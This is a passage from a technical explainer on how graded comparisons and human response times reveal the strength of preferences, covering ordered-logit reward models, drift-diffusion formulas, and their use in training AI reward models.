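Afsharrad and colleagues also tested how well the model predicted the strength of preferences. On 448 test labels, its predictions were within one level of the label 72.5 percent of the time and exactly right 29.7 percent of the time. Always guessing 0 would also do fairly well, because about 55 percent of the labels in HelpSteer2 are within one level of 0 and 22 percent are exactly 0. On the training data, the model was exactly right for 60.2 percent of labels, so much of what it had learned about strength did not carry over to new pairs.

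For comparison, they took models trained with margins, weights or soft labels, froze the scores and then fitted thresholds. These models' predictions were within one level of the test label only 37 to 49 percent of the time, which is worse than always guessing 0. One likely reason is that they fitted the thresholds on training pairs, where a model's score gaps tend to be larger than on new pairs.

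The benchmark results are mixed. The table compares the symmetric version with the best of the margin, weighted and soft-label methods in each case. RM-Bench is a second test of whether reward models pick the better answer.

| Training data and model | RM-Bench, learned thresholds | RM-Bench, best other | RewardBench, learned thresholds | RewardBench, best other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2, Llama | 65.1% | 65.7% | 84.3% | 80.2% |
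| HelpSteer2, Mistral | 64.7% | 63.0% | 77.9% | 80.0% |
| HelpSteer2, Zephyr | 63.7% | 62.7% | 76.8% | 80.7% |
| HelpSteer3, Llama | 67.6% | 67.3% | 80.7% | 80.5% |
| HelpSteer3, Mistral | 60.1% | 62.0% | 74.9% | 75.6% |
| HelpSteer3, Zephyr | 61.5% | 60.9% | 76.4% | 73.0% |

Learned thresholds do best in seven of the twelve comparisons. Their average over all twelve is 71.1 percent, against 69.4 for weights, 69.1 for margins and 66.8 for soft labels. The advantage is modest, and because all the runs used the same random seed, it is unclear how much of it would remain with a different seed. The comparison of 282 errors with 433 comes from the setting where learned thresholds had their largest lead.

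### What sets the unit

The ordered logit measures utility in units of noise. When Ana answers the same question many times, the variation in her answers sets that unit. Reward-model data seldom contain such repeated answers, and a large network can fit most of its training labels.

Afsharrad and colleagues prove that if the scores put every example in its correct band, multiplying all scores and thresholds by the same number above 1 always lowers the loss. For example, if the gap is 2 and the band runs from 1 to 3, the model gives the correct label a probability of σ(1) − σ(−1), which is 0.46. Doubling the scale makes the gap 4 and the band 2 to 6, which raises the probability to 0.76. Multiplying the original scale by ten raises it above 0.999. Enlarging the scale is equivalent to shrinking the noise, and these data show no noise, so no finite scale fits best. Examples in the wrong band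 would keep the scale from growing indefinitely, since their loss rises with it.

In practice the thresholds kept growing during training until the researchers added a regularisation penalty proportional to the sum of the squared thresholds. The strength of that penalty helps determine how large the utilities are. It may also change the ratios between utilities, because squaring makes the penalty heaviest on the outermost thresholds.

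This affects one of the paper's more striking results. When plain Bradley–Terry training ranked a pair wrongly, the two scores were 3.8 apart on average, compared with 0.5 with learned thresholds. Afsharrad and colleagues take this to show that the remaining errors are mild. But the two models use different units, and the penalty shrinks one model's scores, so the errors need to be put on a common scale before they are compared. Dividing each model's errors by its typical score gap would be a start.

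They also tested what happens when annotators use the labels differently, by randomly moving training labels one level up or down. RewardBench accuracy was 84.3 percent with the original labels, between 80.8 and 82.9 percent when they moved a quarter to three quarters of the labels, and 84.6 percent when they moved all of them. They attribute this to the thresholds compensating for the shift.

That explanation works for a shift in one direction. If Ana starts saying "better" where she used to say "slightly better", and "much better" where she used to say "better", the fitted thresholds move down and her utilities stay the same (though her two strongest grades merge). It doesn't work for this experiment, because no threshold can undo moves that go up as often as down. The errors probably did little harm because they cancel out over thousands of pairs, and because moving one level never reverses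 a preference (a label of 1 becomes 0 or 2, but not −1). Replacing labels with completely random ones reduced accuracy much more, to 75.7 percent when half were random and 53.2 percent when all were.

The label "better" means that the difference in utility between two options falls between two thresholds. Those thresholds depend on how the annotators use the word and on a unit that comes from noise or from a penalty, so the label doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of preference. Ratios between utility differences can stay the same when the wording or unit changes, but they depend on another assumption the researcher has to make.

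### How the shape of the noise changes the spacing

The spacing between graded answers depends on the noise distribution we assume. Suppose Ana is indifferent between two options, and over many repetitions she calls the first at least "slightly better" 30 percent of the time, at least "better" 10 percent of the time and "much better" 1 percent of the time. With logistic noise, the thresholds for these answers are 0.85, 2.20 and 4.60, so the band for "better" is 1.8 times as wide as the band for "slightly better". With normal noise, it is 1.4 times as wide. If the probability of passing a threshold instead falls linearly as the threshold rises, the band for "better" is less than half as wide as the band for "slightly better".

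*Sign-SZPO* (2025) shows the effect of such a mismatch on AI training. The experimenters generated choices using a linear relationship between utility difference and choice probability, while most of the training methods assumed a logistic one. Most of those methods did much worse. One still learned useful behaviour because it got the direction of the utility differences right, although its estimates of their size were unreliable.

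Graded answers can help identify the right shape, provided the noise and the thresholds are the same for every pair. Suppose Ana also judges a second pair and calls one option at least "slightly better" 54 percent of the time. Given the thresholds from the first pair, logistic noise predicts that she will say "much better" about 2.7 percent of the time, normal noise predicts 4.4 percent, and the straight line predicts 25 percent. A few dozen answers would be enough to rule out the straight line, but it would take several hundred to tell the other two apart.

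### Vague prompts and blank cards

The noise may also vary between questions. Khorasani and colleagues give each prompt its own noise scale and show that a margin can then mean two different things. Suppose the gap is 3, the margin is 2 and the noise scale is 1. If the margin is an amount of utility, Ana says "better" when the gap is large. The researcher subtracts the margin before dividing by the noise scale, so doubling the noise changes the result from 1 to 0.5. If the margin is a number of noise units, Ana says "better" when the gap is large relative to her uncertainty. The researcher then divides before subtracting, so doubling the noise changes the result from 1 to −0.5.

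To check HelpSteer3, they hid one annotator's judgment at a time and kept the cases where the other annotators agreed on the better answer. The hidden judgment agreed with the others 96.4 percent of the time when the others' average strength rating was low, and 100 percent when it was medium or high. Stronger labels therefore go with more reproducible judgments, but this could reflect larger gaps or less noise, and it doesn't show that the grades are equally spaced.

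Known margins can sometimes determine a prompt's noise scale. Suppose a prompt has three answers, and the margins are 1 for the first over the second, 1 for the second over the third and 2 for the first over the third. Because the first two margins add up to the third, changes in the answers' scores can compensate for any change in the noise scale. If all three margins are 1, they don't add up, and the comparisons can determine the scale, at least when the researcher knows the exact strength of each comparison in noise units. Only 12 of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3, and none in HelpSteer2, had margins that didn't add up.

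Khorasani and colleagues therefore estimated the scales from features of the prompts and limited them to between 0.5 and 2. They don't claim to have recovered the real noise, but the scales helped. On 800 prompts, according to a reward model, an AI model trained with them beat one trained by standard direct preference optimisation 65.3 percent of the time, compared with 56.6 percent for the same method with equal scales.

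Ana could also express strength with blank cards. She puts A, B and C in order and places blank cards between them, adding more where the gap is larger. An older version of the method counts no cards as one step and one card as two, so no card between A and B and one card between B and C gives gaps in the ratio 1:2. This again assumes equal spacing. Grillo and Zappalà (2026), in *Bayesian Deck-of-cards-based Ordinal Regression with Sequential Preference Elicitation*, replace that assumption with an ordered logit in which each number of cards has its own band. They learn the thresholds between bands from the person's answers over several short sessions, and use prior distributions to prevent the same runaway scaling that Afsharrad and colleagues encountered.

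They tested the method on simulated people in 768 configurations. With card counts, their better algorithm ordered 84.6 percent of pairs correctly, compared with 83.5 percent without them, and found the best option 50.2 percent of the time instead of 46.9. After one session, the cards made little difference. These results measure ranking, and the paper doesn't measure how well the method recovers the sizes of the gaps. The simulated people also converted gaps into cards by multiplying and rounding, which made the steps between card counts nearly equal, so the simulations couldn't show whether learned thresholds would recover an uneven scale.

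### Checking a fitted model

The most direct way to check the model is to predict the strength of answers it has not seen. A researcher could fit it to two of Ana's three pairs and predict her graded answers about the third. This tests both whether the gaps add up and whether the thresholds are right. With many annotators, the predictions should be more accurate than those based on the overall frequency of each label and those of a model trained only on the direction of each preference. The graded answers should also improve predictions of plain choices, as they generally did in *Mixed Likelihood Variational Gaussian Processes* (2025), which fits one underlying function to both.

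Refitting with a different noise distribution shows how much the result depends on that assumption. Normal noise is an easy alternative. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) fits the noise as a mixture of three normal distributions, which can reproduce normal noise exactly and logistic noise approximately. If Ana's ratio moves from 1:2 to 1:1.9, the choice hardly matters, but if it moves to 1:4, the researcher should report the range or collect more answers near the thresholds.

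Annotators may also use the words differently. If "better" starts at a gap of 1 for one annotator and at 3 for another, a pooled threshold of 2 describes neither of them. Researchers can detect this by fitting thresholds for each annotator and checking whether they predict that person's later answers better than pooled thresholds do. This check requires each annotator's own answers, so it can't be done with averaged labels. *Moving Beyond Medical Exams* (2025) similarly gives each annotator an offset and a slope when modeling rankings of answers to questions about mental healthcare. The answer that the question's writer preferred always ranked in the top three of five with these adjustments, but sometimes ranked lower without them.

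## How a model of deciding turns response times into strength

Ana has to judge the strength of her own preferences when she gives ratings or graded comparisons, but with response times she only has to choose while a computer records how long she takes. People tend to decide faster when they like one option much more than the other, so a quick choice suggests a strong preference. But she may also choose quickly because she is impatient, or slowly because she has a lot to read. Researchers therefore need a model that separates the strength of a preference from these other causes.

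The most common model of deciding is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff popularised from 1978 onwards. It treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence.

### From noisy evidence to a choice

When Ana chooses between A and B, she collects impressions, some in favour of A and some in favour of B. The model describes what happens in four steps:

1. Her total, X, starts at zero, which favours neither option.
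2. In each short interval dt, X changes by v·dt plus random noise with a mean of zero and a variance of dt. The drift v is the average speed at which evidence accumulates, and the model takes it to be proportional to u(A) − u(B).
3. She picks A when X reaches +b and B when it reaches −b. The boundary b is the amount of evidence she requires.
4. Her decision time, T, is the time X takes to get there.

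The drift adds up in proportion to time, while the spread of the noise grows only with the square root of time. Without boundaries, X would average v after one second, with a standard deviation of 1, and 4v after four seconds, with a standard deviation of 2. If v is small, noise outweighs the drift for a long time and can easily push X to the wrong boundary, whereas a large v usually carries X to the right boundary first. A larger utility difference therefore makes choices faster and more consistent.

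A higher boundary also makes choices more consistent, but it makes them slower, so a researcher can use response times to tell a strong preference from careful choosing.

### The formulas

Palmer, Huk and Shadlen (2005), in *The effect of stimulus strength on the speed and accuracy of a perceptual decision*, give formulas for the model's choice probability and average decision time. Both follow from short arguments. The noise averages zero, so the average total at the moment of choice is v·E[T]. Ana stops at +b with probability P and at −b otherwise, so that average is also b·(2P − 1). Writing m for 2P − 1 gives

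v·E[T] = b·m.

To find P, consider the quantity e^(−2vX). The drift lowers its average and the noise raises it, and the two effects cancel exactly, so the average stays at its starting value of 1. At the moment of choice, this means that

P·e^(−2bv) + (1 − P)·e^(2bv) = 1.

Solving for P, and then using the first equation for the time, gives

P = 1/(1 + e^(−2bv)) and E[T] = (b/v)·tanh(bv).

Here m equals tanh(bv), where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent, which rises from 0 towards 1 as bv grows. The formula for P is the Bradley–Terry formula, as Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026) note in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. If drift equals the utility difference, the Bradley–Terry noise scale s is 1/(2b), so s depends on how careful Ana is.

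A researcher needs to go the other way, from data to drift. Since m = tanh(bv), the product bv is artanh(m), which is half the log odds of her choice. The first equation also gives b = v·E[T]/m. Substituting this for b yields

v² = m·artanh(m)/E[T], and then b = artanh(m)/v.

The drift has the same sign as m. When v is zero, the formula for E[T] becomes 0/0, but tanh(bv) is close to bv for small v, so E[T] approaches b². If Ana is indifferent, she picks each option half the time and takes b² seconds on average, the longest average possible for that boundary. The formula for v² correctly gives zero here, but b must be calculated as the square root of the average time.

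Suppose that Ana's drift is 1 for A over B and 2 for B over C:

| Pair | Boundary | Drift | Picks the preferred option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two options she likes equally | 1 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 s |
| A over B | 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 0.76 s |
| B over C | 1 | 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 s |
| A over B, more carefully | 2 | 0.5 | 88.1% | 3.05 s |

For A over B, m is 0.762 and artanh(m) is 1, so v² = 0.762/0.762 = 1. For B over C, m is 0.964 and artanh(m) is 2, so v² = 1.928/0.482 = 4. The drifts are therefore 1 and 2, and the calculation recovers the ratio of 1:2.

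In the last row, the boundary is doubled and the drift is halved. This leaves bv at 1, so Ana still picks A 88.1 percent of the time, and we can't detect the change from her choices alone. But she now takes four times as long to choose, and the formulas correctly return a drift of 0.5 and a boundary of 2.

Response times are least informative about weak preferences. Palmer and colleagues calculate that at 75 percent consistency, the average decision time is still 91 percent of its maximum. For strong preferences, the average decision time is close to b/v, so doubling the drift v nearly halves it, even when choices are already almost unanimous and hardly change.

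### What has to stay constant

Let the drift be proportional to the difference in utility, v = k·(u(x) − u(y)), where k converts that difference into the speed of the evidence. The formulas above set the size of the noise, σ, to 1. With σ included, the log odds of choosing x are 2bv/σ², and the average time is (b/v)·tanh(bv/σ²).

If b, v and σ all double, both formulas give the same results, so researchers have to fix a unit, as in the Bradley–Terry model. They usually fix the noise, σ. Donkin, Brown and Heathcote (2009) report in *The overconstraint of response time models* that psychologists set σ to 0.1 or 1. A drift of 0.1 with σ at 0.1 is equivalent to a drift of 1 with σ at 1, and the choice doesn't affect Ana's ratio.

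Setting the noise to 1 for every pair assumes that all pairs are equally noisy, which may be false. Donkin and colleagues point out that fixing it for one pair is enough to set the unit, provided something else, such as the boundary, is the same for all pairs. They reanalysed an experiment on detecting faint images, in which the fastest responses were 87 milliseconds slower in the hardest condition than in the easiest. The standard model predicted too small a shift. Letting the noise vary between conditions improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

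There is also a simpler way to use times, which *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) builds on. Dividing m by the average time gives v/b, so if the boundary is the same for every pair, the ratio of these numbers is the ratio of the drifts. This shortcut and the full formula fail under different conditions. The table shows the estimated ratio of Ana's two preferences when the truth is 1:2 and something changes for B over C only:

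| What changes for B over C | Log odds of choices | Full formula | Shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1:2 | 1:2 | 1:2 |
| Boundary doubles | 1:4 | 1:2 | 1:1 |
| Noise doubles | 2:1 | 1:1 | 1:2 |
| Boundary and noise both double | 1:1 | 1:1 | 1:1 |
| Link factor k doubles | 1:4 | 1:4 | 1:4 |

The full formula still works if the boundary changes, but not if the noise does, because it measures drift in units of noise. The reverse is true of the shortcut. If the two disagree, the boundary, the noise or both have changed. If they agree, both may still have changed in the same proportion. Drifts therefore convert to utilities most reliably when the noise, the boundary and the link factor all stay constant across Ana's pairs.

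An experimenter can help keep Ana's boundary the same across pairs by showing them in random order. Boag, Innes and colleagues (2025), in *An Expert Guide to Planning Experimental Tasks For Evidence-Accumulation Modeling*, explain that the model assumes people set their boundary before they see the options. If Ana doesn't know which pair is next, she can't prepare to be careful with one and quick with another. This argument works well for pairs of snacks, but less well if one pair concerns a medical treatment, because she may recognise the subject at a glance and become more careful before she has compared the options.

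The link factor is harder to control. It could be higher for a familiar pair, or for one that holds Ana's attention. The link may also not be a straight line. If drift grows with the square root of the utility difference, drifts of 1 and 2 mean that the second preference is four times as strong as the first. Palmer and colleagues could test the form of the link because they knew how strongly the dots on a screen were moving. Nobody has an independent measure of Ana's utilities to compare with her drifts.

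Her choices between A and C provide a partial test. If the link is a straight line, the drift for that pair should be 1 + 2 = 3, with an average decision time of 0.33 seconds. If the link is a square root, the utility gaps are 1 and 4, which add up to 5, so the drift should be about 2.24 and the average time 0.44 seconds. She would choose the option she prefers 99.8 percent of the time in the first case and 98.9 percent in the second, so her decision times would distinguish the two cases much better than her choices. Three options still can't rule out every curved link, or a link factor specific to one pair, but more options would narrow the possibilities.

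The parameters must also stay constant while Ana makes a single decision and when she returns to the same pair. Boag and colleagues warn that a short deadline can make people accept less and less evidence as time runs out. Over a long session, people may learn, tire or become impatient. When Ana repeats a choice, she may also remember what she chose last time, and her response time would then reflect how quickly she remembers it.

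### Time spent reading and moving

Ana's recorded response time also includes non-decision time, which she spends taking in the options and pressing a button. The usual extension of the model adds a constant t₀:

average response time = t₀ + (b/v)·tanh(bv).

Non-decision time delays every response without affecting what the person chooses. It includes the movement for a key press, which takes about 0.16 seconds on average, according to Boag and colleagues.

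Suppose that t₀ is 0.3 seconds for both of Ana's pairs. Her average response times are then 1.06 and 0.78 seconds. A researcher who treats these as decision times gets

v² = 0.762/1.062 = 0.717 for A over B, and v² = 1.928/0.782 = 2.466 for B over C.

The estimated drifts are 0.85 and 1.57, so the ratio becomes 1:1.85 instead of 1:2. The shortcut gives a worse estimate of 1:1.72. In both cases, the error makes the stronger preference look weaker than it is, because the same delay adds proportionally more to a short decision. The estimated boundaries are a warning sign. They are 1.18 and 1.27, although the true boundary is 1 for both pairs.

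A delay that differs between pairs can distort the ratio more. If reading and pressing take 0.3 seconds for A and B but 0.6 seconds for B and C, a researcher who subtracts 0.3 seconds from both response times gets a ratio of 1:1.57. Sawarni and colleagues note that researchers often treat non-decision time as constant in choices between images, but that it may depend on the text when the options are written. A few tenths of a second matter in Ana's example, and reading two long chatbot answers can take far longer.

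### Estimating the model from three averages

If t₀ is unknown, the researcher has to estimate the drift, the boundary and the non-decision time for each pair. The EZ method, which Eric-Jan Wagenmakers and colleagues published in 2007, calculates all three from the share of choices for the preferred option and the mean and variance of the response times. It assumes that Ana starts out unbiased and that her drift, starting point and non-decision time don't vary between repetitions, as *The EZ diffusion model provides a powerful test of simple empirical effects* explains.

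The variance is useful because a constant delay doesn't change it. Write L for the log odds, ln(P/(1 − P)), and V for the variance. In the notation used here,

v⁴ = L·(P − 1/2 − L·P·(1 − P))/V.

The boundary is then L/(2v), and the non-decision time is the mean response time minus (b/v)·m. This is the method of moments, which sets the model's predicted statistics equal to those in the data and solves for the parameters. Ana's variances are 0.342 seconds squared for A over B and 0.103 for B over C. The formula then gives v⁴ = 1 and v⁴ = 16, so the drifts are again 1 and 2. The predicted decision times are 0.76 and 0.48 seconds, which leaves 0.30 seconds of non-decision time for each pair.

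The method needs no special software, and a researcher can apply it to published averages without the original data. Its weakness is that a single odd response can distort the variance. Suppose Ana's mind wanders during one of 200 choices between B and C, and she takes 5 seconds to respond. If her other responses fit the model exactly, the estimated drift drops from 2 to about 1.71. *Sequential Effects on Reaction Time Distributions* (2024) mentions such lapses, along with fast guesses, as a common objection to the method.

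Unanimous choices again imply an infinite gap. A common remedy, which *Attention Networks in Deaf Youth* (2026) applies, is to move the share of choices by 1/(2N), where N is the number of repetitions. If Ana picks B every time, 20 repetitions give a share of 97.5 percent and 200 give 99.75 percent. With the same variance of 0.103, the estimated drift is 1.93 for 20 repetitions and 2.30 for 200, so for the strongest preferences the estimate depends partly on the number of repetitions.

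Chávez De la Peña and Vandekerckhove (2025) tested a statistical version of the method in *An EZ Bayesian hierarchical drift diffusion model for response time and accuracy*. They simulated 1,000 data sets for each of 150 designs. The method recovered average drifts well but often underestimated the average non-decision time. They recommend using it to find what makes the parameters differ rather than to measure their exact values. The ratio of Ana's preferences depends on the values of both drifts, so there is reason to be cautious about it.

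### Estimating the model from every response

Likelihood methods use each choice together with its time. For any proposed drift, boundary and non-decision time, the model gives the probability density of, say, picking A after 0.9 seconds. The researcher multiplies the densities of all Ana's responses and looks for the parameters that make the product largest. No formula gives these parameters, so the researcher needs numerical software, such as DMAT and fast-dm, which *Empirical validation of the diffusion model for recognition memory* lists. The method also requires the original data, with accurate times.

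With noise set to 1, the density of choosing A after a decision time t is e^(bv − v²t/2) multiplied by a function of b and t. The density for B is the same function multiplied by e^(−bv − v²t/2). The ratio of A's density to B's is therefore e^(2bv), which doesn't depend on t. So if the parameters are constant, Ana's rare choices of the option she likes less should take as long, on average, as her other choices.

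This gives the researcher a way to check the model. Suppose that Ana's drift is 0 on half the trials and 2 on the other half, with a boundary of 1. She picks the preferred option 74 percent of the time and takes 0.74 seconds on average, so the formula for v² gives a drift of 0.58, although her average drift is 1. The researcher can detect the problem from the response times, because her minority choices take 0.98 seconds on average and her majority choices take 0.66. Boag and colleagues describe the same pattern, and add that variation in the starting point between trials makes the minority choices faster instead. Fuller versions of the model include both kinds of variation, but estimating them takes many more responses.

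If the researcher already knows the boundary and the non-decision time, the maximum-likelihood estimate of the drift is b·m divided by the average decision time, which is the same as the shortcut. Its standard error is about one over the square root of the total time, in seconds, that Ana has spent deciding. For gaps of 1, 2 and 5, the earlier method took about 80, 150 and 2,400 plain choices. With response times and a boundary of 1, reaching the same precision takes 64 seconds of deciding for each gap, or about 70, 85 and 160 repetitions. Response times therefore add little for weak preferences and a great deal for strong ones, if the model is right.

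In practice, the researcher has to estimate the boundary too. Echenique and colleagues show that this can be done from response times alone, because the fastest decisions depend mostly on the distance to the boundary and hardly at all on the drift. They developed the method to estimate an average over many people, but the argument also holds for one person. The method requires an accurate correction for non-decision time, because any delay left in the response times makes the fastest decisions look slower.

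Boag and colleagues recommend about 200 repetitions for each condition, with at least 5 percent of choices, or ten, going to the less common answer. Simpler versions of the model, in which only one parameter differs between conditions, may need only 50 to 100 repetitions. Ana picks C over B only 1.8 percent of the time, or three or four times in 200 repetitions, so she would need about 560 repetitions to pick it ten times. The researcher can instead fit all her pairs together with one boundary and one non-decision time. The closer pairs then determine these two values, and the response times for B over C determine the drift for that pair. But if Ana was more careful with B and C than with the other pairs, this fit will underestimate how strongly she prefers B to C.

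## Using response times from real decisions

The drift-diffusion model recovers Ana's ratio of 1:2 if she behaves exactly as the model assumes. Real response times also depend on reading, practice and distraction, so how well they measure the strength of a preference has to be tested empirically.

### What recorded times reveal

Konovalov and Krajbich (2019), in *Revealed strength of preference*, analysed four sets of choices about money: two about gambles (61 and 39 people), one about waiting for a larger payment (41) and one about sharing with a stranger (30). They described each person's preferences with one or two numbers, such as loss aversion, which is how much more heavily a person weighs a loss than an equal gain. Each question has a value of that number at which a person would be indifferent between the options. For a coin toss that wins $12 or loses $7.50, that value is a loss aversion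 of 12/7.5 = 1.6. In all four data sets, people took longest over the questions closest to their own point of indifference.

The response time for even one decision carried some information about loss aversion. All 61 people in the first gambling experiment started with that coin toss, and 44 turned it down. Those who rejected it faster tended to be more loss-averse, judging by all 30 of their choices (rank correlation 0.43). The relationship is modest. If loss aversion and speed are roughly normally distributed, speed alone would correctly show which of two of these people was more loss-averse about 65 percent of the time. The correlation was similar among the 17 who accepted the coin toss (0.41), but with so few people it could be due to chance.

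Konovalov and Krajbich also tried three ways of estimating people's preferences from many response times. The table shows how well each agreed with estimates from the same people's choices:

| Preference | Time limit | Speed on lopsided questions | Drift-diffusion model | Slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | None | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Impatience | 3 s | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| Dislike of getting less than the other person | 10 s | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
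| Dislike of getting more than the other person | 10 s | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.56 |

The lopsided questions are those most people answered the same way, and those correlations cover only the 19 to 26 people who gave the popular answer every time. Although these people made identical choices on the lopsided questions, their response times still helped to rank them.

The other two methods ignore the choices and use only response times. One response time doesn't show which option a person chose, but comparing it with the time taken on a second question can. Raising a delayed payment from $40 to $50 makes the decision easier for someone who prefers to wait, and harder for someone who prefers $25 today. The slowest-tenth method takes the slowest 10 percent of a person's answers, works out what value would make someone indifferent on each of those questions, and averages the values. Its estimates were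 closer to the choice-based ones than the drift-diffusion model's in all four rows. The method works because very slow choices happen almost only near indifference, while quick ones happen at any strength of preference. But it finds only the point of indifference, so the sizes of the other preferences come from an assumed utility formula.

These comparisons between people also assume that everyone is equally quick and careful. When Konovalov and Krajbich let the drift-diffusion parameters differ from person to person, three of the four correlations rose to between 0.53 and 0.74, but the fourth fell to 0.09. They also had to drop 16 of 39 people from the waiting data because the estimates hit the limits of the permitted range.

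Ana's ratio compares her own response times with each other, and the best evidence on such comparisons comes from questions people answered twice. In the gambling data, people had taken 2.36 seconds over choices they later reversed and 1.40 seconds over choices they repeated. In the waiting data, the times were 1.36 and 1.17 seconds. The difference remained after adjusting for the estimated utility gap, so a slow answer suggests that the person might choose differently next time.

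John Clithero's *Improving out-of-sample predictions using response times and a model of the decision process* (2018) tested whether response times help predict choices between new pairs. According to *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, 31 people compared each of 17 snacks with the same reference snack, ten times each. Clithero fitted a drift-diffusion model to these answers and used it to predict the same people's choices between pairs of snacks. Konovalov and Krajbich describe the result as an improvement in prediction. The design suits measuring strength because the model has to predict each new choice from the difference between two estimated gaps, each between a snack and the reference. However, predicting choices correctly is easier than estimating the ratio of the gaps correctly.

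### Inferring preferences without the diffusion model

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that response times can reveal the direction of a preference under much weaker assumptions. Suppose Ana repeatedly chooses between x and y. On each trial, she has a momentary utility difference D, which varies randomly around an average of u(x) − u(y). She picks x if D is positive and y if it is negative. Her response time is r(|D|), where r can be any decreasing function, so she responds faster when the difference is larger, whichever option she picks.

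Let p be the share of trials in which she picks x. Let F_x(t) be the share of her x choices that she has made by time t, and F_y(t) the same for y. She prefers x to y, or is indifferent, if

(1 − p)·F_y(t) ≤ p·F_x(t) for every t.

In other words, whatever cutoff we set for response time, she has chosen x at least as often as y within it. If she has chosen x more often within some cutoff, her preference is strict.

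To see why, take any time t and let v be the momentary difference that produces it, so r(v) = t. Ana has chosen x by time t when D is at least v, and y when D is at most −v. The condition therefore means that

P(D ≥ v) ≥ P(D ≤ −v) for every v above zero.

The average of D is u(x) − u(y). It equals the area under the left-hand side minus the area under the right-hand side, both taken over all positive v. The left-hand side is never smaller than the right, so u(x) − u(y) can't be negative.

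The condition avoids the mistake in the earlier example, where a person picks x 75 percent of the time but prefers y. In that example, D is 1 in three quarters of trials and −7 in the rest. The large negative differences make the person quick to choose y, so y outnumbers x among the fastest choices and the condition fails. It also fails with x and y swapped, because x outnumbers y across all choices. The response times therefore don't reveal which option the person prefers.

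Lopsided noise of this kind can arise naturally, for example when a person's attitude to risk varies from trial to trial. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe such a person choosing between $1 for certain and a 1-in-20 chance of $20. The person takes the $1 in 60 percent of trials, but the gamble has the higher average utility because it is sometimes much better and never much worse. Someone who assumed symmetric noise would wrongly conclude that the person prefers the $1.

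The condition is loose enough to be useful. Any data from a model with symmetric noise satisfy it in the right direction, as do data from a drift-diffusion model with a constant or falling boundary. It still holds if the times contain additional noise, provided that noise is independent of the choice. A sticky key for y could break the condition because it would delay only choices of y.

### From the direction to the size of a preference

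If the noise is symmetric, researchers can also use response times to tell which of two preferences is stronger. Let d be the average of D, and suppose it is positive. By symmetry, D is above 2d as often as it is below zero, so Ana picks x faster than r(2d) as often as she picks y at any speed. If she picks A over B in 73 of 100 trials and B in the other 27, r(2d) is therefore the response time of her 27th-fastest A choice. If she picks B over C in 88 of 100 trials, it is the response time of her 12th-fastest B choice. The pair with the shorter of these two times has the larger d, provided the same function r applies to both pairs. Comparing average or median response times doesn't guarantee the correct ranking.

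Symmetry also allows a test for a ratio of 1:2. D is above d half the time, so Ana has chosen the preferred option in half of all trials by time r(d). If the gap between B and C is twice the gap between A and B, r(d) for the larger gap equals r(2d) for the smaller one. So by the time she has made 27 of her A choices, she should also have chosen B over C in 50 of 100 trials. The test doesn't require specifying the shape of the noise or of r.

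This test depends on where the noise comes from. In the drift-diffusion model, the utility difference stays the same and the noise comes from the evidence. With drifts of 1 and 2 and a boundary of 1, the two moments would be 0.26 and 0.40 seconds, so the test would put the ratio below 1:2 even though it is exactly 1:2. The rule for ordering the gaps still gives the right answer, with moments of 0.26 seconds for A over B and 0.11 seconds for B over C.

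If the noise is Fechnerian, meaning it has the same distribution for every pair, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues can also predict how often Ana will choose A over B from her choices and response times for A against C and B against C. They find the time by which she has chosen B over C in half of all trials. The share of trials in which she has chosen A over C by that time, say 73 percent, is the predicted probability that she chooses A over B. This is easy to check by having her choose between A and B repeatedly. Without response times, the same prediction would require assuming a specific noise distribution, such as the logistic.

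### Using times to train AI systems

All of these results rely on repeated choices between the same options. AI developers rarely have such data, so their methods have to combine answers about different pairs of options.

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* studies a bandit algorithm, which decides what to ask next as it learns. The algorithm must find a person's favourite option using a limited amount of their time. It asks a batch of questions about pairs of options, estimates the options' utilities, drops those with the lowest estimates and repeats. Each option's utility is a weighted sum of its features, so an answer about one pair also helps to estimate the utilities of other options.

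The experiments used data from three studies of food choices, with 42, 31 and 39 people. The researchers fitted a drift-diffusion model to each person's data and used the fitted models to simulate answers to the algorithm's questions. The algorithm was consistently less likely to pick the wrong favourite when it used response times as well as choices. Ignoring non-decision time noticeably distorted Ana's ratio in the earlier example, but it did little harm here because the algorithm only needs to identify the top option. The simulated people followed the model exactly, so the experiments show how useful response times are when the model is true.

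Sawarni and colleagues address a problem with estimating the expected response time for a pair that each person sees only once. Let Y be 1 if the person picks the first option and −1 otherwise, let T be the decision time, and set the boundary to 1. The shortcut formula then gives the utility gap as the average of Y divided by the average of T. A simple method first trains a model to predict the average time, t, and then chooses the gap g that minimises the average of

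(Y − g·t)².

Any error in t causes an error in the estimated gap. If Ana's true gap between B and C is 2 and t is 20 percent too low, the estimate is 2/0.8 = 2.5.

Their robust version adds a rough first estimate of the gap, h, which can come from choices alone. It minimises the average of

(Y − (T − t)·h − g·t)².

The new term uses the actual times to correct the predicted one. Writing g₀ for the true gap and t₀ for the true average time, the answer is

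g = g₀ + (t₀ − t)·(g₀ − h)/t.

The errors in t and h now multiply, so the result is accurate if either t or h is accurate. With t still 20 percent too low and a first estimate of 1.8, the estimated gap is 2.05.

In simulations, this method estimated utilities more accurately than either the simple method or choices alone, and its advantage over choices grew as preferences became stronger. The most realistic test used Pick-a-Pic, a collection of about 500,000 AI-generated images. A reward model supplied the utilities, and a drift-diffusion model generated both the choices and the response times. The test therefore doesn't show whether people's response times would be too noisy for the method to help.

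### Using only the order of times

Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, make weaker assumptions about response times. They sort comparisons into groups within which times should be comparable, such as answers from one person, and use only the order of the times in each group. A faster choice counts as a sign of a stronger preference, but not of one that is stronger by any particular amount. The method works as follows:

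1. Within each group, rank the comparisons from fastest to slowest.
2. Add an imaginary comparison with a gap of zero at the bottom of the ranking.
3. Train the reward model so that its utility gaps make the observed rankings as probable as possible.

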